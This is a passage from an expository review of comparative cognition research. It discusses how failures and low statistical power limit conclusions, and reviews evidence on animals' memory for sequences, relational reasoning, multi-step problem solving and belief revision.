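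Colombo and Scarf propose that species differ mainly in how much researchers have to adjust for contextual variables before an animal succeeds. This is easier to test than Macphail's original claim because researchers can count the adjustments and the training trials. But the count depends on which version of a task they start with. Most of these tasks already suited primates, so pigeons needed the adjustments. In the food-choice task based on the feeding habits of cleaner wrasse, the fish succeeded in the original version, while the capuchins needed a different one.

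## What the tests show about the limits of animal cognition

Even many failures can't prove that a species lacks an ability, because the next animal might succeed, or the same animal might succeed with different equipment. One such success can show that an animal has the ability, provided nothing simpler explains it. Failures can still make a limit very likely if researchers have ruled out the other explanations for them.

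### What a failure can establish

An animal may fail a test because it lacks the ability or because the test's design keeps it from showing the ability. For instance, great apes did badly in one version of the paddle-box and much better in another. A species may also seem to lack an ability because researchers tested too few animals, or unusual ones. Suppose 30% of bonobos could learn a certain task. If researchers picked four bonobos at random, there would be a 24% chance (0.7<sup>4</sup>) that none could learn it. With 20 bonobos, the chance would be less than one in a thousand.

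A study's power is its chance of detecting a real effect, and researchers usually aim for 80%. *Beyond the null* cites a review in which only 10–20% of animal behaviour studies exceeded that level. Most of the others would have been quite likely to miss a real effect.

Before calling a failure a limit, researchers need evidence on four points.

| What to show | How to show it | Explanation this rules out |
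|---|---|---|
| The animal was trying | Mix in easy trials with the same reward | Boredom, fear or lack of appetite |
| It had mastered the parts of the problem | Test each part separately | Trouble with one part, such as remembering a single picture |
| The equipment suited it | Include a version with no puzzle to solve | Poor eyesight or a weak grip |
| It also failed in other formats | Use a different apparatus, sense or kind of response | A fault in one test |

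Motivation is a plausible explanation for differences in test scores, but it is hard to prove. *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence* describes a study in which 200 pheasant chicks tried three foraging tasks. Chicks that did well on one task did not consistently do well on the others, which suggested that motivation mattered more than ability. But noisy scores would produce the same inconsistency, so easy trials would have been better evidence of motivation.

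Evidence from several task formats is the kind researchers have least often. *Trialling Meta-Research in Comparative Cognition* surveyed 116 experiments on how animals deal with physical objects, covering 43 species, and found that the trap-tube was the most common task. If many species fail the trap-tube, they may all be failing for the same reason, unrelated to the ability being tested. Even repeating one experiment exactly is difficult. *Replications in Comparative Cognition* points out that researchers have few animals, their estimates are noisy, and two groups of animals may really behave differently.

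Changing a test's format can reverse its result. Chimpanzees did badly when they had to choose a container by working out what someone wrongly believed. But Bräuer and colleagues describe studies that recorded chimpanzees' gaze instead, and the chimpanzees looked in advance at the place where a person would mistakenly search for an object.

Researchers also tend to overstate failures. *Reporting and interpreting non-significant results in animal cognition research* found that 84% of titles and 64% of abstracts presented statistically non-significant results as showing no effect. Fewer than 5% of the articles discussed how large an effect might be. If some dogs do not score significantly above chance in a set of trials, that does not establish that dogs as a species do not understand gravity.

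### How weak statistics affect successes and failures

In *The statistical fragility of animal cognition findings* (2025), Mizuno, Pollo and colleagues reanalysed 28 meta-analytical papers, which pool the results of many earlier studies, to find out how far publication bias had distorted the results. Publication bias arises because striking findings are more likely to be published than disappointing ones. Its usual signs are larger effects in small studies than in big ones, and in early studies than in later ones. The researchers estimated what each pooled effect would be without these patterns.

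Before the correction, 31 of the 48 pooled effects were statistically significant. Eighteen of the 31 then lost significance.

| Average | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Power of an original study | 17% | 9% |
| Power of a meta-analysis | 82% | 45% |
| Exaggeration of significant effects in original studies | 2.9 times | 7.8 times |
| Significant effects in the wrong direction, original studies | 2.7% | 9.9% |

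The corrected power of original studies is lower than in psychology (36%) or neuroscience (21%), and about the same as the lowest estimates from medicine.

Suppose researchers run 200 studies with 9% power, and the effect they are looking for is real in 100 of them. They detect nine of the real effects. At the usual significance threshold of 5%, they also get about five false positives, so nine of the 14 significant results (64%) are real. The other 186 studies find nothing significant, but 91 of them (49%) have missed a real effect. A negative result therefore lowers the probability of a real effect only from 50% to 49%, and the researchers learn almost nothing from it. With 80% power, a negative result would lower the probability to 17%.

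Low power also makes the successes look more impressive than they are. A study with 9% power can normally reach significance only if it overestimates the effect more than threefold. The first report of a remarkable ability is therefore likely to overstate it, and a smaller effect in a later study does not necessarily mean that the later study was flawed. Researchers can also inflate the effect by leaving out animals that failed to complete the task.

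These averages don't apply directly to puzzle tests. Many of the 28 papers examined how stress, diet or sleep affects learning in rodents. Mizuno, Lagisz and colleagues found in *Systematic mapping and bibliometric analysis of meta-analyses on animal cognition* that only six of 49 meta-analyses tested whether animals had a particular ability at all. The calculation also assumes that the true effect is the same size in every study in a meta-analysis, although effects probably differ between species and tasks. Small studies can also report larger effects for reasons other than publication bias.

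A study of only a few animals can still give convincing evidence about those animals if each one completes many trials. A monkey that gets 400 of 500 two-choice trials right is not guessing. But its score is weak evidence about other monkeys, and a difference between two small groups is weak evidence of a difference between two species.

### Memory for the order of events

Of the proposed limits on animal cognition, limited memory for sequences has the most data behind it. *Memory for stimulus sequences* (Ghirlanda, Lind and Enquist, 2017) combined 108 experiments on 14 species of birds and mammals. In a typical experiment, a pigeon saw two coloured lights, one after the other. It got food for pecking after one sequence, AB, but not after BA, AA or BB. Pigeons took 1,000 trials per sequence to reach 85% correct, while people passed 95% within 25.

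Ghirlanda and colleagues included only experiments in which the animals could easily recognise the individual lights or sounds and learn the same kind of task with single stimuli. Rats, for example, can learn to tell two single stimuli apart in 10 to 50 trials but may need thousands to tell two sequences apart. Comparisons within one experiment are even more persuasive, because boredom or poor eyesight would affect both of the problems being compared. Pigeons learned to distinguish BAB from AAA with 95% accuracy in about 300 trials, but hardly improved at distinguishing BAB from AAB in about 2,000 trials.

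#### Fading traces

To explain this pattern, Ghirlanda and colleagues propose that animals don't store the order of arbitrary events. Each stimulus leaves a memory trace that strengthens while the stimulus is present and fades afterwards. If *m* is the strength of a trace, from 0 to 1, its rate of change is:

- *r*<sub>up</sub>(1 − *m*) while the stimulus is present
- −*r*<sub>down</sub> *m* while it is absent

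When the animal has to choose, it responds according to how strong each trace is at that moment. Two sequences should be harder to tell apart the more similar the traces they leave.

Suppose, for example, that each stimulus lasts one second. A trace rises halfway from its current strength to 1 each second its stimulus is present, and loses 60% of its strength each second it is absent. After the sequence AB, the trace of A has risen to 0.5 and fallen to 0.2, while the trace of B is at 0.5. If the two strengths are used as coordinates, each sequence is a point on a graph, and the distance between any two sequences is the distance between their points.

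| Sequence | Trace of A | Trace of B | Distance from AB |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0 |
| BB | 0 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| BA | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| AA | 0.75 | 0 | 0.74 |

An animal with this kind of memory should confuse AB most often with BB and least often with AA, and real animals do. An animal that remembered what came first and what came second would find all three comparisons about equally easy. Across 68 sets of data, the model's predictions were off by an average of 5.9 percentage points.

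*Sequences and animal intelligence* (Lind and Jon-And, 2025) applies the model to an experiment with zebra finches. The birds learned to respond to ABA and BAB, but not to AAB, ABB, BAA or BBA. When tested on longer sequences, they responded to ABAB and mostly ignored ABBA. If they had learned the rule "respond if the first and last sounds match", they should have done the opposite. The traces explain the result, because ABAB ends in BAB, which the birds had learned to respond to, and ABBA ends in BBA, which they had learned to ignore.

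The model fits well, but another might fit better. Watanabe and Tsuji (2026), in *Budgerigars show limited learning in a visual XYX/XXY sequence task*, object that Ghirlanda and colleagues did not compare the model with other explicit models within each species.

#### The test with bonobos

The 2017 analysis included no great apes, but Lind, Vinken and colleagues (2023) later tested four bonobos in *A test of memory for stimulus sequences in great apes*. The screen turned blue and then yellow, or the reverse, or showed the same colour twice. The bonobo had to press one button after a target sequence of two different colours and another button after any other sequence. After an average of 2,370 trials, the bonobos still performed at about chance, averaging between 46% and 52% correct on each sequence in their last 120 trials. Five students averaged 79% correct after about 22 trials.

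One bonobo, Kanzi, is an apparent exception, but his scores of 61% to 63% on all four sequences over the whole experiment are weak evidence that he had learned them. After an error, the program repeated the same sequence until the bonobo got it right, and the researchers counted these repeats. An animal that guessed, then switched buttons after every error, would be right on its first attempt half the time and on its second attempt otherwise. It would average 1.5 responses for each correct one and score 67% without knowing anything about order.

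Two of the bonobos were also tested on one component of the task, remembering a single coloured square. They chose correctly about 86% of the time with no delay, 71% after two seconds and 54% after ten. In the sequence task, the first colour disappeared only 1.3 seconds before the buttons came up, so rapid forgetting of single colours doesn't fully explain the failure. However, the second colour may have interfered with the memory of the first.

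A direct test of the trace model was uninformative. Kanzi and another bonobo, Teco, saw two pictures in a row, then chose among four that included those two. The researchers varied how long each picture stayed on the screen. In the worked example, showing A for four seconds and then B for half a second would leave A with the stronger trace (0.59 against 0.29), so an animal guided by traces should tend to choose A. When the bonobos chose one of the two pictures they had seen, they chose the more recent one about three quarters of the time, but how long it had been shown made no clear difference.

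#### Giving the order a purpose

Reindl, Seed and colleagues suspected in *Humans may not have a uniquely enhanced sequence memory* (2025) that animals fail these tasks partly because they have no cue that order matters. The colours have no natural connection with each other or with the buttons. People, who grow up with stories, music and recipes, are more likely to guess that the sequence matters.

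In one version of the test, an experimenter dropped food and a ball of paper towel into an opaque tube. If the paper towel went in first, it blocked the tube and the food stayed within reach. If the food went in first, it fell through into a box. The subject could point to the tube or choose a less attractive reward elsewhere. In a comparison condition, the same order predicted the better reward, but that reward came from a separate box, so there was no visible reason for the connection.

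| | Order has a physical effect | Order is only a signal |
|---|---|---|
| Adults, average correct | 81% | 69% |
| Children aged 3 to 11, average correct | 78% | 52% |
| Chimpanzees that completed 300 test trials | 3 | 0 |
| Chimpanzees that reached the learning criterion | 1, after 324 trials | 0 |

Children tested without the physical connection did not score as well as those tested with it until they were 11. This is good evidence that the arbitrary version measures more than memory for order, since a ten-year-old can remember which of two things happened first. The evidence from chimpanzees is much weaker, because only the youngest of the group succeeded and none finished the comparison condition. The capuchins and squirrel monkeys never reached the main test, because all but one of them failed the training.

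Lind, Wartel and colleagues (2025) argue in their reply, *Results from Reindl et al. (2025) support rather than challenge the sequence hypothesis*, that they would expect one slow success among the chimpanzees, because fading traces can distinguish AB from BA with enough practice. They also say that people reached the criterion much faster. This is true of only three of the 39 adults, who reached it within their 12 test trials, although the group's average score was high. Their most useful suggestion is to compare how hard an animal finds it to distinguish AB from A, from BA and from B. These problems should get harder in that order for an animal that relies on traces, but be about equally hard for one that remembers sequences.

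#### Rats that counted back through smells

The strongest evidence against the hypothesis comes from rats. In *Replay of incidentally encoded novel odors in the rat* (Sheridan, Bonner and Crystal, 2024), rats smelled a list of 4 to 11 scented lids, one at a time, then chose between two of the scents. They got a large reward for picking the third from last. They couldn't tell when a list was about to end. Always choosing the more recent scent would not work, because the wrong scent came sometimes before and sometimes after the right one. The rats reached at least 75% correct after about 25 sessions of roughly four lists each.

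The researchers then gave seven trained rats a surprise test. The rats looked for food in a maze where the lids had always been unscented, but this time the lids had scents the rats had never met in training. Afterwards, the researchers took each rat to the usual testing arena and offered it two of those scents. All seven chose the scent that had come third from last. If the rats had been guessing, the chance of this would have been 1 in 128.

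A rat might manage this without storing order if it had learned to choose a scent whose trace had faded by a particular amount. An earlier experiment by Panoz-Brown and colleagues makes that explanation less likely. According to *Transitional gradation and the distinction between episodic and semantic memory*, rats chose the second-to-last scent in one arena and the fourth-to-last in another, with over 80% accuracy. *Neuroscientist's Behavioral Toolbox for Studying Episodic-Like Memory* reports that they did so after waiting an hour. Lind and Jon-And write that traces disappear within seconds to minutes, so they should have been useless to the rats by then.

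Barker, Evuarherhe and Warburton (2019), in *Remembering the order of serially presented objects*, found that rats that had encountered four objects one at a time spent more time exploring the earlier ones. It made no difference whether the objects had appeared five minutes or an hour apart. Fading memory alone does not easily explain this result either.

Defenders of the hypothesis could reply that smell is a special case for rats, since Ghirlanda and colleagues exclude sequence abilities that evolved for a particular purpose, such as learning birdsong. But nothing suggests that rats evolved to count back through a list of spice smells. If defenders explained every success as a special adaptation, the hypothesis would become as hard to refute as Macphail's.

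The slow learning is well established. Researchers have found it with lights, tones and song syllables, in many species and laboratories, so a fault in one apparatus can't explain it. The claim that other animals never remember order faithfully is much less certain, because the rats apparently did remember it faithfully.

#### Producing an order and using one

Monkeys are better at producing sequences than at recognising them. In *Non-human primates can flexibly learn serial sequences and reorder context-dependent object sequences* (2025), Wen, Neumann and colleagues taught rhesus macaques to choose five objects in a set order, then changed the order when the background changed. The result doesn't contradict the trace hypothesis, because the macaques were learning what to do next and did not have to recognise a sequence they had just watched.

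Even a test that requires watching may not require memory for order. *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events* describes monkeys that had learned to look at five photographs in turn and then pick which of two had appeared earlier. A monkey could do this by choosing the photograph it remembered less strongly. That method would fail if the earlier photograph were shown for much longer, because the monkey would then remember it more strongly.

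Antoun, Murugan and colleagues (2026), in *Can monkeys and apes use sequence order to resolve perceptual ambiguity?*, asked whether animals use a learned order to interpret something unclear, as people do when the position of "book" in "book a place" shows them that it is a verb. Two macaques and Kanzi learned to sort shapes into rounded, squared and pointed ones, and to select one of each in that order. The researchers then replaced one shape with an ambiguous mixture, such as one between rounded and squared. People who selected a mixture in the rounded shape's place tended to call it rounded afterwards, but the animals' choices did not depend on the mixture's place in the order.

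All three animals had learned both parts of the problem, the categories and the order. By the last phase, the macaques selected the shapes in the right order about 80% of the time and Kanzi 58%, compared with 17% expected by chance. But each macaque needed more than 80,000 trials in total, and three other bonobos dropped out before the main test. The task also did not reward the animals for using position to judge the shape. The result shows that these three did not do so spontaneously, but leaves open whether they could learn to.

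### Reasoning about relations between relations

In a relational matching test, an animal sees two identical pictures, AA, and has to choose between BB and CD. Neither pair contains picture A, so the animal must notice that the pictures in BB are related to each other in the same way as those in AA. In *Darwin's Mistake* (2008), Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli argued that other animals can respond to relations they perceive but that only people reason systematically about relations between relations.

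Some animals pass the relational matching test. Fagot and Thompson (2011) reported that six of 29 baboons learned relational matching after intensive training. Smirnova and colleagues (2015) first trained two hooded crows to match single items by features such as colour and shape. The crows then tended to choose correctly on relational problems, without any training on that kind of problem. The crows are the stronger counterexample, since thousands of rewarded trials could have taught the baboons a more specific solution.

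Both results have a simpler explanation, which Penn and colleagues had already raised against such tests. AA looks uniform and CD looks varied, so an animal could match one uniform display with another without comparing relations. Researchers could remove this cue by using a relation other than sameness. If the sample were a large circle to the left of a small one, the choices could be a large square to the left of a small one and a small square to the left of a large one. The choices would be equally varied and would differ only in the relation. An animal could still memorise "large on the left", so the relation would have to change from trial to trial.

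Young children also find relational matching hard. Reindl and colleagues describe studies in which preschool children preferred to match the objects themselves. Four-year-olds succeeded after practising a simpler matching task, even though nobody explained the rule. Putting the problem into a story about causes also helped. These children evidently could compare relations but did not at first see that the task required it. The same may be true of the 23 out of 29 baboons that failed.

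#### Budgerigars with sounds and pictures

Sequences can also test whether an animal recognises relations. To recognise that two new sequences both have the pattern XYX, an animal has to notice that the first and third items match, whatever they are. Spierings and ten Cate found that budgerigars could do this with sounds. After learning to tell XYX from XXY, five of six birds distinguished sequences made of entirely new sounds, and Watanabe and Tsuji report that the birds performed above chance from the first presentation. Lind and Jon-And are unconvinced because the birds received rewards for correct responses to the new sounds and could have learned during the test. That objection is weaker for choices the birds made before receiving any reward for the new sounds.

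Watanabe and Tsuji repeated the experiment with pictures to test whether the ability extended beyond hearing. Two of their four budgerigars failed to learn the first set of sequences in more than 10,000 trials. A third failed when the researchers added new pictures. The fourth completed the training but did not apply the pattern to new pictures, and its errors suggested that it had memorised particular sequences. Eight of ten students learned the task in an average of 28.5 trials and made no mistakes with new pictures.

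The difference between the results for sounds and pictures fits the idea that budgerigars, which keep learning new calls throughout their lives, have a special ability with sound. But the two experiments used different birds, and the pictures may have been a poor test, since each was on the screen for a fifth of a second, with a tenth of a second between them. Slower pictures would help to show whether the limit is in vision generally or in this presentation. Either way, testing budgerigars only with pictures would have led a researcher to the wrong conclusion about what they can do with sound.

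### Inventing a solution with several steps

Lind and Jon-And use a simple formula to show why long solutions are hard to discover by trial and error. An animal that can perform *m* different behaviours has *m*<sup>*l*</sup> possible sequences of length *l*. If *r* of those sequences lead to food, the animal will need about *m*<sup>*l*</sup>/*r* attempts to find one. With ten behaviours and one correct sequence, a three-step solution takes about 1,000 attempts and a ten-step solution about 10 billion. Wild chimpanzees take nearly four years to combine the five basic actions for cracking a nut with stones.

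Rewards along the way make the problem far easier. If each correct step of the three-step solution were rewarded, the animal could find the steps one at a time, in about 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 attempts. Animals can also learn to value a sight or object that regularly precedes food, which then works as a reward for the step before it. Lind and Jon-And argue that this lets animals learn long chains of behaviour without remembering the whole sequence.

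In *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, Bridges and colleagues (2024) gave bumblebees a two-step puzzle box. A bee had to push one tab out of the way before it could push another to reach sugar water. Bees in untrained colonies never opened the box, even with up to 24 days of access. The researchers could train bees to open it only by temporarily rewarding the first step. But when untrained bees foraged alongside trained ones, about a third learned both steps without ever being rewarded for the first.

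The demonstrators' success shows that bumblebees can perform both steps, and the observers' success shows that bees can learn the steps without a reward in between. The other bees therefore failed only at discovering the solution. A likelier explanation than the number of possible sequences is that bees soon abandon an action that brings no food, so few push the first tab long enough to find out what it does. With ten behaviours, two steps should take about 100 attempts, and many bees had weeks to make them, so the number of sequences doesn't fully explain the failure.

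Whether any animal invents a solution also depends partly on how many are tested. If one bee in 1,000 would eventually open the box unaided, a test of 200 bees would include no solver 82% of the time. Large colonies in the wild might occasionally produce such a bee, and the others could then learn from it.

The limit doesn't apply to animals in general, since one of Auersperg's cockatoos and a few of the mice opened their lockboxes without help. Those boxes were easier than the formula suggests because an animal did not have to start again after each mistake. A mouse that touched the four mechanisms at random would need only 16 touches on average if every touch worked and nothing closed again. If every mistake closed the whole box, the mouse would have to make four correct choices in a row, which would happen by chance only one time in 256. Researchers could measure the limit more directly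 by giving animals two versions of the same box, one that keeps their progress and one that resets after each mistake.

### Changing a belief in the light of evidence

Many philosophers have treated the ability to revise a belief when better evidence arrives as a mark of human rationality. Schleihauf and colleagues (2025), in *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, tested this ability with two containers, one of which held food. A chimpanzee received evidence for one container and made a choice, then received evidence for the other and could change its choice. The evidence varied in strength, since seeing food is better evidence than hearing a rattle.

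The chimpanzees tended to switch when the new evidence was stronger and to keep their first choice when it was weaker. They would not have shown this pattern if they had always followed the latest clue or always kept their first choice. But a chimpanzee could still succeed with a fixed rule such as "sight beats sound". To test for something more flexible, the researchers also showed the chimpanzees that earlier evidence had been misleading, and the chimpanzees took this into account. A fixed ranking of clues would not produce that result, because the clue itself had not changed.

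Povinelli and Henley's objection about past experience applies here too, because chimpanzees may have learned over a lifetime how much to trust each kind of clue. But they would still be comparing and reconsidering clues, not just reacting to the latest one. The finding is compatible with a poor memory for order, since a chimpanzee can weigh two pieces of evidence without remembering which came first.
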